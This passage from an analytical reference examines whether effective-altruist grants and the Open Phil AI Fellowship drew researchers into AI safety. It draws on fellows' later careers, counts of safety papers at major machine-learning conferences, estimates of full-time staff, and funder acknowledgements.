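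There may also have been few professors with safety projects ready to fund. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, wrote that its staff had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects they found when they looked for missed opportunities. This is some evidence that earlier grants had not created a large pool of academics eager to do this work. But Favaloro also blamed a shortage of grantmakers, and an understaffed funder may miss good projects.

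### Students in funded laboratories

Professors may contribute more to AI safety by employing students than by working on it themselves. A professor can add a safety project without giving up their old subject, but doctoral students are still choosing theirs. One professor can also train many students, some of whom will continue working on safety at companies or start their own laboratories.

Much of a funded professor's output can depend on other people, as it does in Bau's laboratory. He became an assistant professor in 2022, so the grant arrived just as he was starting to build a research group. He is the first author, usually the person who did most of the work, on only one of his 36 entries for 2025 and 2026. That entry is a white paper advising the White House on AI policy, written with Hadfield-Menell and two others. Rohit Gandikota is the first author of seven papers with Bau since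 2023, mostly on controlling what image generators produce or on removing concepts from AI models. Bau's list does not identify his students, and some of his co-authors work elsewhere, so authorship is only a rough guide to whom he trained.

Some of these students may have wanted to work on safety from the start. The 80,000 Hours directory is meant to help such people find a supervisor. If a student uses it to find a funded professor and then writes a thesis on misalignment, the grant may have paid for a place without changing anyone's interests. The student may even have interested the professor in safety. A student who joined the lab for another reason and became interested in safety there is better evidence that the funding drew someone into the field.

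Adding students to the count can also make one grant look like several successes. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), two authors thank Coefficient Giving for the same technical safety grant. If both are new to the field, the grant has brought in two people, but crediting their joint paper to each of them would count it twice. The opposite mistake is to count grants as people. He He, who was on the 2022 list, is also one of three leaders of a later $2,077,350 project in Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, so a count of grants would include her twice.

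The safest method is to list each person once, with the date they first did safety research, and to record grants and papers separately. This matters most for students with more than one source of EA money. Otherwise, a doctoral student who held an Open Phil AI Fellowship while working for a funded professor would count as a success for both programmes.

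## Where did the funded doctoral students go?

Open Philanthropy published the name of every doctoral student who won its AI fellowship, with a few sentences about what each was studying at the time. This makes the fellowship easier to assess than the grants to professors, because anyone can compare what the fellows do now with what they did before the fellowship. The fellowship also had a good chance of changing its winners' careers, because most were at an early stage and Open Philanthropy gave them "a broad mandate" to think about which kinds of research would be most valuable. For the first four classes, it planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, so someone interested in computer vision could get to know people who worried about much more capable systems.

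| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost | Applicants | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | More than 180 | Under 4% |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | More than 175 | Under 5% |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | More than 380 | Under 3% |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,300,000 | 397 | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | Not published | Unknown |

The 2021 row uses Good Ventures' figures. Open Philanthropy's lower estimate, $1,000,000 for four fellows, would reduce the total cost from $9.0 million to $8.7 million. The average fellowship cost about $220,000. All the sums are estimates made at the time of the awards, before anyone knew what later tuition would cost. The 2022 fellowships cost less, about $167,000 each, probably because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid half the cost of five fellows.

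### What the fellows were already studying

Open Philanthropy judged applicants on the same four criteria every year: academic record, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and a desire to centre their research on AI's large, long-term effects. But the winners' interests changed a great deal between 2018 and 2022. The table below classifies the 41 descriptions according to this reference's own reading. The "narrow" column counts fellows whose descriptions are about getting AI to act on what people want or value, or about keeping more capable systems safe. "Broad only" covers fellows who described work on robustness, fairness, explainability or reliability.

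| Class | Narrow | Broad only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 15 | 13 |

Some fellows are hard to classify. According to Open Philanthropy, one member of the 2020 class wanted to develop algorithms that could eventually answer questions people cannot. Training AI on problems too hard for its human supervisors is an important topic in alignment, but the description did not mention safety, so this fellow is in the last column. Moving a few such fellows between columns would not remove the trend, because nobody in the first class described narrow safety research and eight of the eleven people in the last class did.

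Under the narrow definition, 13 fellows were already in the field when they won their fellowships, so the money could have drawn in at most 28. Under the broad definition, it could have drawn in at most 13. The true limits could be a little higher, because some applicants may have relabelled ordinary machine-learning research as AI safety.

By 2022 more students were studying alignment before they applied, so Open Philanthropy would have found more of them even with the same criteria. FLI's involvement may also have mattered, since all five fellows whose costs it shared described narrow safety research.

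At least five of the eleven 2022 fellows had already studied or worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. One of them, Adam Gleave, had been a doctoral student there since 2017 and, according to Open Philanthropy, was in his fifth year when he won the fellowship. If EA money brought him into the field, it was probably through its support for CHAI.

### Where 14 of the fellows are now

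The next table is this reference's own count of the research that fellows do now, based on their own or their employers' pages. It covers 14 people: the whole 2018 class and seven members of later classes. The count does not cover fellows marked "not traced", who may still be in the field.

| Class | Narrow | Broad only | Neither | Not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
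| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 6 | 4 | 4 | 27 |

Only the 2018 row gives a usable rate. The count includes the seven later fellows because CHAI's *Our People* lists them, and people with ties to a safety centre are more likely than other fellows to still work on safety.

Five of the 14 have academic posts. Two work at OpenAI, one at Meta, and one at the research centre of the engineering company Bosch. Two others founded or direct safety nonprofits, and none works for a government. CHAI lists the remaining three as doctoral students at Berkeley, but they may have left, because its list can be out of date. It still includes two other students who were leaving in June for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the university's AI research laboratory (BAIR, 2026).

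The 2018 class has had the longest to change direction, but as far as public profiles show, none of its seven fellows has changed category. Three were working on broad safety topics when they won and still are. The other four have done neither kind of safety research, before or since. One of them is Noam Brown, who had already created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) connected that work to the reasoning models he now studies at OpenAI, which do more computation before they answer. Another works on ChatGPT, and a third studies how people and their brains process language. The fourth wants to build AI models for medicine and biology, and the University of Toronto lists him as an assistant professor on leave.

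The three who work on broad topics have also stayed close to their original subjects. One wanted robots to learn safely in uncertain surroundings. Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Our People* lists him as a research scientist interested in safe exploration, or letting a machine learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits. That page may be old, but TU Darmstadt's *Alessandro Giacomo Bottero* lists a paper he co-wrote on a similar problem under 2026. Ruth Fong, who later won one of the 2022 alignment grants, wanted to understand and explain what happens inside neural networks. Princeton University's *Ruth Fong* still lists explainable AI among her interests. If all such research counted as narrow safety research, Fong would belong in the "narrow" column both in 2018 and now, so she would still not be a newcomer.

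### Two borderline cases

Of the 2018 class, Aditi Raghunathan has come closest to moving into narrow safety research. As a student she wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair, especially when someone is trying to fool it. She is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes her work similarly, as building robust systems with guarantees. But according to TWIML's *Aditi Raghunathan*, she wants to find the root causes of failures in frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and to make those models safer and more reliable.

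Whether this is a change of subject depends on which failures she studies. If a frontier model gives a wrong answer because a question is worded unusually, that is a robustness problem much like the ones she worked on in 2018, whereas misalignment would be a new subject for her. The descriptions of her work are too short to tell which it is, so the table lists her under "broad only". Much of machine learning has moved to frontier models since 2018, and a researcher could have followed without encouragement from a funder. After the fellowship, Open Philanthropy also helped fund her research group, along with Apple, Google and a Schmidt fellowship, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*.

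Smitha Milli, a 2019 fellow, may have moved the other way. Open Philanthropy wrote that Milli wanted to make machine-learning systems "more value-aligned", for example by working out what people prefer even when they behave irrationally. Milli now works in Meta's AI & Society group, where the research includes measuring the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm and designing objectives that make such systems better for society.

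An algorithm that maximises clicks when its users would prefer something else is clearly misaligned. But it is a present-day product with no prospect of escaping human control, and Milli's research on it also resembles ordinary work on the social effects of technology. The table therefore lists Milli under "broad only", though CHAI could reasonably see this research as a natural continuation of Milli's doctoral work there.

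### How much the definition matters

In the 2018 class, the retention rate is zero out of seven under the narrow definition, or one out of seven if Raghunathan counts, and three out of seven (43%) under the broad definition. Nobody in the class was doing narrow safety research to begin with, so the low narrow rate means that few or none of them took it up, not that the fellowship lost safety researchers.

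Even 43% may be no higher than the rate among students who never had a fellowship. BAIR published short descriptions of 37 of its doctoral students graduating in 2026. Only one, a student of Russell's, gave AI safety as a main focus. About ten others mentioned robustness, fairness, interpretability, or the safety of robots and vehicles, so about 30% of this group did safety research by the broad definition. With only seven fellows, the difference between 30% and 43% is one person. The comparison is rough, since the two groups graduated years apart and many of the Berkeley students work on robots, but it shows how easily an ordinary machine-learning student can meet the broad definition.

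Of the 14 fellows in the count, six (43%) do narrow safety research, or eight (57%) if both borderline cases are included. Under the broad definition, the share is 71%. The possible range for the whole fellowship is much wider because 27 of the 41 fellows are missing from the count. Between 6 and 33 of the 41 could be doing narrow safety research, not counting the two borderline cases as such.

Seven of the 14 fellows described narrow safety research when they won, and six of them still do it. None of the other seven clearly does it now. This is what we would expect if the fellowship supported people who were already committed to safety and rarely changed the minds of people who were not. But those seven are too few to establish that, especially since they all come from the first class.

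The untraced fellows could change the result. The 2019 and 2020 classes have 15 untraced members who did not describe narrow safety research at the start, more than any other part of the fellowship. They had several years to change direction while language models improved quickly. If four or five of them now work on alignment, the fellowship will look much better at recruiting than it does based on the 2018 class alone, although progress in AI would be an obvious alternative explanation.

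### Universities, companies and nonprofits

Some fellows who do safety research will do it at an AI company, and it isn't clear whether the funder should welcome that. The three fellows traced to OpenAI and Meta don't seem to be on teams that work on catastrophic risk. But CHAI's former students include Rohin Shah, who works on the technical safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer, who is on OpenAI's model safety team.

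Open Philanthropy wanted more skilled people to work on preventing catastrophes, and by that standard these two are clear successes. A researcher inside a company can often study its newest models before outsiders have access, and colleagues can use a good result immediately. A university researcher may have to wait for the public release and then persuade the company to act on the findings.

But Open Philanthropy also wanted to build up AI safety inside universities, where a professor can bring many other people into the field. Dylan Hadfield-Menell left CHAI to become a professor at MIT, and a student he advised there has since started a doctorate at CHAI. Another former CHAI student, Dorsa Sadigh, became a professor at Stanford and supervised someone who came to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher and then became a professor himself. By 2020, one of the fellowship's 2018 winners was supervising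 a member of that year's class. Someone on a company safety team can mentor junior colleagues, but usually can't admit doctoral students or decide what a department teaches.

A fellow who joins a company is a loss to universities only if they would otherwise have stayed in one. Of the 22 Berkeley students who gave BAIR a definite next job, 17 were going to companies, four to universities and one to both. With so many AI graduates leaving for industry, a fellow's realistic alternative to a safety team may have been a product team rather than an academic career. Academia would still lose out if the best potential professors were the ones who left, and a count of job titles can't rule that out.

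Nonprofits complicate this choice because a founder can create jobs for others. Gleave founded FAR AI, where another former CHAI student, Vael Gates, is now head of community. Dan Hendrycks, a fellow from the 2020 class, directs the Center for AI Safety. Gleave and Hendrycks both described safety research in the fellowship's announcements, so neither case is evidence that the fellowship changed anyone's direction. But if the fellowship made either organisation more likely to exist, its largest effect could be on people who were never fellows.

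### CHAI's former students

CHAI lists 15 alumni who were doctoral students. Five of them work for major AI companies, five for safety nonprofits, three for universities and two for other companies. At least eight seem to work in narrow AI safety, although two of these have jobs in research management or community-building and may no longer do much research themselves.

Eight out of 15 is well above the 2018 fellows' zero or one out of seven. But CHAI is devoted to AI safety, so many of its students chose it for that reason. The two groups also overlap, because Gleave, Hendrycks and Milli were CHAI students as well as Open Phil AI Fellows.

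Unlike the fellowship, the list isn't a complete class. CHAI decides whom to include, and it counts some people whose doctorates began before the centre existed. At least one of its doctoral graduates, who now works at Google DeepMind, is listed as an affiliate instead of an alumnus. A dated announcement provides a small check on the more recent entries. In it, CHAI (2021) congratulated five people who were leaving, including two with doctorates from Berkeley. One was Hadfield-Menell, and the other was joining the self-driving car company Cruise. A third person, a former postdoctoral researcher, was becoming an assistant professor at Oregon State University.

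### What other safety fellowships report

Shorter training programmes appear to have much higher retention. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay analysed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. A third had been at MATS, the mentorship programme that Berger praised. Clay estimated that about 80% of the 647 were still working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits.

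Clay warned that this figure was only a rough indication. He had used AI tools to collect the information and his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. The profiles also came only from people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship and had not yet had a chance to leave. When a reader asked how many worked for leading AI companies outside the safety teams, Clay put the number at around 30, or 4.5%.

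MATS's survey of its alumni has a similar weakness. It received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, but answering was voluntary, and alumni who had stayed in touch or done well were much more likely to reply. The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Their answers are useful as personal accounts but do not measure what the programme changed.

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it is not a fair standard for the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Clay chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job in the field, so most of their participants presumably wanted one. Open Philanthropy accepted students interested in any AI topic and supported them for years, during which many people change their plans. Clay's figure also includes policy and other non-technical jobs, which a count of machine-learning researchers would exclude.

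Clay found one possible sign that the programmes reach new people. Only 12.4% of the 647 had done another safety fellowship beforehand, which he took to mean that most came from outside the usual sequence of programmes. But someone can spend years reading about AI risk, or work on it at university, without doing a fellowship. Clay also suspected that people leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. He did not try to estimate how many would have entered AI safety anyway, and asked for help working it out.

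### Why high retention would prove little

The fellowship's criteria created a selection effect by favouring people who were going to do safety research anyway. In the four years for which numbers exist, Open Philanthropy chose about 1% to 5% of applicants.

With so many applicants, the effect could be very large. Suppose that 20 of the 397 people who applied in 2021 would have become safety researchers whether or not they won. If the funder could recognise those 20, it could choose all five fellows from among them. All five would then do safety research, so retention would be 100% even though the fellowship had changed no one's career. No funder can judge applicants that well, but Open Philanthropy could get some indication by reading what they had already published and asking what they planned to do next.

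The same problem affects the centres and training programmes. According to CHAI, Shah was already convinced that building safe AI was important when he joined the centre in the fourth year of his doctorate. He had begun in program synthesis, which is ordinary computer science, and now works full-time on AI safety, so he otherwise looks like the kind of mainstream researcher that EA funders hoped to attract. The centre gave him somewhere to do the work and supervisors who understood it, which may have been essential, but it did not supply his original motive.

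Selection also makes the 2018 class a better test than the 2022 class of whether the money could change someone's subject. Eight of the eleven 2022 fellows were already doing alignment research, so if nearly all eleven are doing it in ten years' time, that will be little evidence that the fellowship had an effect. All seven 2018 fellows had some interest in the long-term effects of AI, but none described narrow safety research. If even a few of them had gone on to work on alignment, that would have been stronger evidence of an effect than a much larger number from 2022.

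The fellowship could still have helped even if it didn't change anyone's topic. A student who was already interested in alignment might have dropped it if the only funding available was for a different project, or if nobody nearby took the subject seriously. But many of the fellows were strong enough to find support elsewhere. At least three of the 41 also won doctoral fellowships from Google, Microsoft and a US defence programme. For students like these, the freedom to choose a topic and the company of other fellows may have mattered more than the stipend.

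## How much has safety research grown in machine learning?

If effective altruist funding drew many mainstream researchers into AI safety, more safety papers should appear at the conferences where those researchers publish. The number published there each year has grown more than a hundredfold since 2019. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers the three leading machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Together they have accepted 55,794 papers since 2019.

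| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML. The study does not yet include NeurIPS, which scheduled its acceptance decisions for 24 September (*Call For Papers 2026*) and the conference for 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026).

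The latest growth looks smaller than it was because the 2026 count doesn't include NeurIPS. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 papers that year, which leaves about 6,960 for ICLR and ICML. The study found similar shares of safety papers at all three conferences. If 6.1% of the ICLR and ICML papers were about safety, the two conferences had about 420 safety papers in 2025, and more than twice as many in 2026.

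The conferences have grown, but this explains little of the increase. They accepted about four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, there would have been about 40 in 2026 instead of 999.

The growth came late, with about 91% of the safety papers dating from 2024 or after. By the end of 2022, seven years had passed since the Future of Life Institute's first competition and Open Philanthropy had chosen all five classes of fellows, yet only one accepted paper in a hundred was about safety. Research takes time to appear, and students take longer to train, so the delay does not rule out an effect from the funding. But the sharpest rise followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave many people in machine learning other reasons to work on safety.

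### How a language model sorted the papers

Nobody could read 55,794 papers for a study like this, so a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read their titles and abstracts. It put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, which covers frontier AI and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the work. The model's instructions and its reasoning for every safety paper are published online.

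The safety class is closer to the narrow definition of safety research than to the broad one, since it excludes most work on fairness and reliability. But it doesn't match what EA funders paid for. Truthful and honest AI was one of the four directions in Open Philanthropy's 2022 call for alignment projects, and a paper on that subject could easily end up in the truthfulness class instead. The safety class also includes research on adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with deliberately altered inputs), much of which has no particular connection to advanced AI. The study lists the fuzzy boundaries between classes as a limitation, and it has no score for relevance to extreme risks because language models turned out to be bad at judging this.

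The study also gives no error rate for the sorting, and errors matter most in the early years, when there were few safety papers. If the model mislabeled one ordinary paper in 500 as safety research, it would add about five false entries in 2019, more than half of the nine in the table. In 2026 it would add about 22, which would hardly affect the total. The model could also have missed early papers on safety problems, written before the field settled on its present vocabulary. The hundredfold increase is therefore much less certain than the tenfold increase since 2023.

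A large part of safety research comes out as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts rather than conference papers. Some of the growth in conference papers may therefore come from people who were already in the field and began submitting their work to conferences, not from newcomers.

### Which topics grew

Interpretability and alignment training account for 1,114 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 48%.

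| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to act on people's intentions or preferences | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models hard to fool | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Preventing harmful use or output | 199 | 9% |
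| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | | 267 | 11% |

Interpretability and alignment training have uses well beyond safety. Developers may study what happens inside a model to make it faster or more accurate, and companies train models on human preferences partly because people prefer to use the result, as with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Excluding interpretability lowers safety's share of all papers accepted since 2019 from 4.2% to 3.0%, and excluding alignment training as well lowers it to 2.2%.

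The topics closest to the original worry about losing control of AI are much smaller. The study found 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned), and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour). Another 55 papers test for dangerous capabilities. These four topics total 103 papers over eight years, less than 5% of all 2,328. The 103 papers give a very different impression of how many researchers came to work specifically on loss of control than the full set does.

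A topic can grow because new people arrive or because people already there start describing their work differently. Which explanation is more likely varies by topic. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and its researchers could move on to red-teaming chatbots without changing subject much. Robustness and red-teaming together make up a quarter of the safety papers. Hardly anyone at these conferences studied scheming or tested for dangerous capabilities before 2023, so papers on those topics are better evidence of a real change in what people study. But some of their authors will have come from organisations that already specialised in safety.

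An older project tried to exclude work that would have happened anyway. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its maintainers called papers by Hendrycks, the 2020 fellow, "very borderline" and would probably now leave them out, because someone would probably have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The maintainer had no complaint about their quality. This test is strict, and applying it to the conference papers would probably remove much of the work on robustness and some of the work on interpretability. It is also hard to apply, because it requires guessing what researchers would have done without that worry.

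The two projects give opposite results for the only year-on-year change they both cover. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists less technical safety research for 2020 than for 2019, while the conference study's count rose from 9 papers to 26. Both results could be right. The database's maintainers found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references in review articles, so they were likely to miss newcomers in ordinary computer-science departments. The conference study includes such newcomers but leaves out everything safety organisations published elsewhere.

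The study counts papers and organisations but not authors, so it doesn't show how many authors are new to safety research. Someone could find out, because the study links each safety paper to its page on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review, and NeurIPS requires every author to have a profile there. They could list everyone who wrote the 2,328 papers, look up what each person had published before, and count those whose first safety paper came after a career in something else.

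Without such a list, it is very uncertain how many people wrote the papers. At five authors per paper, the 999 papers from 2026 would have about 5,000 authors if nobody worked on more than one, and about 1,250 if everyone worked on four. Many of them may also have written only one safety paper between other projects.

### A much wider count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has counted AI safety research across the whole scholarly literature. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over those years, but safety was still only about 2% of all AI research.

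ETO chose to define AI safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. This includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring, testing, and much research on how people and AI systems interact. It excludes most work on privacy in machine learning, so some papers that the Future of Life Institute credited to its 2015 competition would probably not qualify. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent clusters. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in the field were annoyed, and others pleased, that "AI safety" had widened to cover more than existential risk.

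To apply the definition, analysts first labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to predict those labels, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on the results to recognise safety research. ETO considered including an article's year of publication in the rules. If the rules treated a recent date as evidence of safety research, the method itself produced some of the measured growth. ETO asks readers to treat all its figures as estimates.

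ETO's 2% figure and the 8.3% figure for the conferences differ in almost every respect, so comparing them doesn't show that safety is four times as popular at the top conferences as elsewhere.

| | Conference study | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Fairly narrow | Broad |
| Where the research appeared | Three conferences | Journals, conferences and preprints with English titles and abstracts |
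| Years | 2019 to 2026 | 2018 to 2023 |
| Safety papers | 2,328 | About 45,000 |
| Safety's share | 8.3% in 2026 | About 2% over the whole period |
| Share of what | Papers the three conferences accepted | All AI research in ETO's database |

Comparing similar years explains most of the difference between the conferences' figures and ETO's. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or just under 1%. ETO's share for nearly the same period was about twice as high, as one would expect from its broader definition. The conferences' 2026 figure is higher mainly because it comes three years later, after the steepest growth. The denominators still differ. ETO's *Documentation* describes a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles in every discipline, and its AI research includes much applied work that would never go to NeurIPS.

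A six-year average also hides any change within the period. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research overall more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. Safety research grew by 315% in the same period, to just over four times its starting level. Its share must therefore have risen, but at most roughly doubled. At the three conferences, the share roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, before the main surge.

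In ETO's newest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, the broad field's output rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Of the ten countries with the most articles, the United States grew most slowly, although most of the professors on the EA grant lists worked there. This is only weak evidence against an effect of EA grants, because the United States started with far more articles, and a small amount of narrow safety research could grow very fast within a large, slow-growing total. Still, crediting EA grants with the broad field's growth would require further evidence.

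Comparing editions is also risky. The American share of safety articles was 40% in ETO's first edition, 30% in the next and 21% in the newest. Some of that fall is probably real, since other countries' output grew faster. But the editions also cover different years, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on where authors work.

### What citations add

Citations might show whether mainstream researchers who don't do safety research still pay attention to it. Other authors had cited the average safety article in ETO's 2018 to 2023 data 28 times, compared with 16 times for the average AI article. Safety research therefore gets attention from other researchers, at least under the broad definition. The average is weaker evidence about narrow safety research, because widely cited work on fairness or explainability could raise it on its own.

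The average number of citations per paper also doesn't measure how many people work in a field, because a few famous papers can account for most of the citations. In ETO's newest data, highly cited articles (the top 10% for their year) make up about 14% of American safety articles but received about 68% of the citations. The people citing safety articles may be doctors, lawyers or engineers who have never done safety research, and a small group of authors who often cite one another can raise the average.

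New arrivals may lower a field's average citations per article, because their papers have had little time to collect citations, so a funder who judged recruitment by citations would overlook them. The average for safety articles fell from 33 in ETO's first edition to 28 in the second, while the number of articles rose from about 30,000 to 45,000. The average for all AI research stayed at 16. Unusually many of the safety articles came out in 2023, the last year of the data, so the drop isn't evidence that people were losing interest in safety. Similarly, Indian articles average only 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, even though India's output grew fastest.

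### Estimates of full-time staff

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety research, and in 2025 he put the number at about 600. His estimate for governance, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500 over the same period. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

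McAleese used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety at each. His technical list has 70 entries, from the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 staff down to individuals working alone. The list is rough, and Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. Each organisation has a single staff figure and a starting year, so McAleese's 21% annual growth rate seems to depend more on when organisations began than on when they hired people.

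Counts of safety researchers at companies depend heavily on the definition used. McAleese's list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. By contrast, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. Most of them are on the teams that prepare companies' models for release. Counting them would nearly double the technical total, but few would have needed philanthropic help to enter the field, because the AI industry pays for most of this work.

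McAleese's estimates are weakest for universities, where EA academic funding was supposed to have its effect. About 16 of the active entries are university groups, with roughly 130 staff, or about a fifth of the total. Of the professors on Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant list, David Bau, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and He He have entries for their groups, and Samuel Bowman has one for a group that closed in 2024. Roger Grosse and Victor Veitch have none, though both joined the Future of Life Institute's community of safety researchers. Mila, the Montreal institute that Open Philanthropy funded in 2017, is also missing, although it led 46 safety papers by the conference study's count. That count is probably too high, because the study assigned papers to Mila too loosely, but Mila certainly has some safety researchers.

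A reader who does technical safety research at a university told McAleese that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and so had greatly underestimated the field. The reader said that many academics work on safety, some nearly full time, without using the label or belonging to a group that does. McAleese agreed, and said his list would leave out, for example, someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

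The conference figures support this criticism. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff only doubled. People at safety organisations may have begun to publish more at conferences, but they would have had to publish far more to account for the whole difference. More likely, many of the papers came from researchers who aren't on his list, including some who work on safety only part of the time. Even if McAleese had found them, five professors who each spent one day a week on safety would add only one full-time post to his estimate.

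## How much of that research did EA money pay for?

The conference study could check the full text of roughly 2,300 safety papers. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 of them, or about 5%, the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker, in 10, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 8. Those add up to at most 138 papers, or 6%, since authors may have thanked more than one of the three in the same paper. Grants from these funders therefore can't directly explain most of the growth in safety research at the leading machine-learning conferences. But acknowledgements are an imperfect record of who paid for a paper, and the true share could be nearly twice as high.

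### How acknowledgement analysis works

Counting the papers that name a funder involves some judgement at every step. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, did it by hand for 7,510 cancer papers with at least one UK author. They first searched the full texts for every mention of money. Most were in the acknowledgements, but some were in a separate funding section, a footnote or a statement about conflicts of interest. They then decided whether "support" meant money, because authors also thank people for equipment, data and advice. If they couldn't tell, they left the organisation out. Next they merged different names for the same funder, such as the German Research Foundation and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft. Finally they counted the papers, counting each funder at most once per paper.

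Automatic methods are much faster but make more mistakes. Web of Science, a large database of research papers, correctly identified 93% of the cancer papers that named a funder. But when both it and the researchers found funders for a paper, its count differed from theirs 32% of the time. In one case the authors wrote that nobody had funded their study, then listed organisations that had paid for other work at their institutions. The database recorded all those organisations as funders of the study.

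The conference study also automatically searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, which should prevent many mistakes like the one in the cancer data. But this kind of search would miss authors who use a funder's new name if the list had only the old one. Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving, and Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the Long-Term Future Fund as the Transformative AI Fund.

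### Papers from outside the tracked organisations

About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to at least one organisation or funder on the list. The study reports 2019 and 2026 separately, and subtracting those figures from the totals gives a rough figure for 2020 to 2025.

| Years | Papers checked | Papers with a link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020 to 2025 | About 1,300 | About 445 | About a third |
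| 2026 | 954 | 150 | 16% |

These percentages include papers that EA money may not have paid for, because the list includes the laboratories of AI companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A paper by DeepMind staff counts as linked even if Google paid for all of it. About 480 of the 600 linked papers contain no thanks to Open Philanthropy.

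Most of the growth came from people with no visible link to the list. The study checked 945 more papers from 2026 than from 2019, and papers without a link account for 800 of the increase, or 85%. That share would fall to 81% if the 45 safety papers from 2026 that could not be retrieved all had a link, and to 69% if the study missed half of the real links in 2026.

The fall from 56% to 16% is less reliable, because one paper more or less would have changed the 2019 share by 11 percentage points. The middle row is a better basis for comparison, and suggests that the share has roughly halved. Most of the papers in that row date from 2024 and 2025, so the fall was quick. Some of it may not be real, because authors normally leave acknowledgements out of the anonymous drafts they send to conference reviewers. If the study used such drafts for some of the newest papers, it would have missed funders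 named in the final versions.

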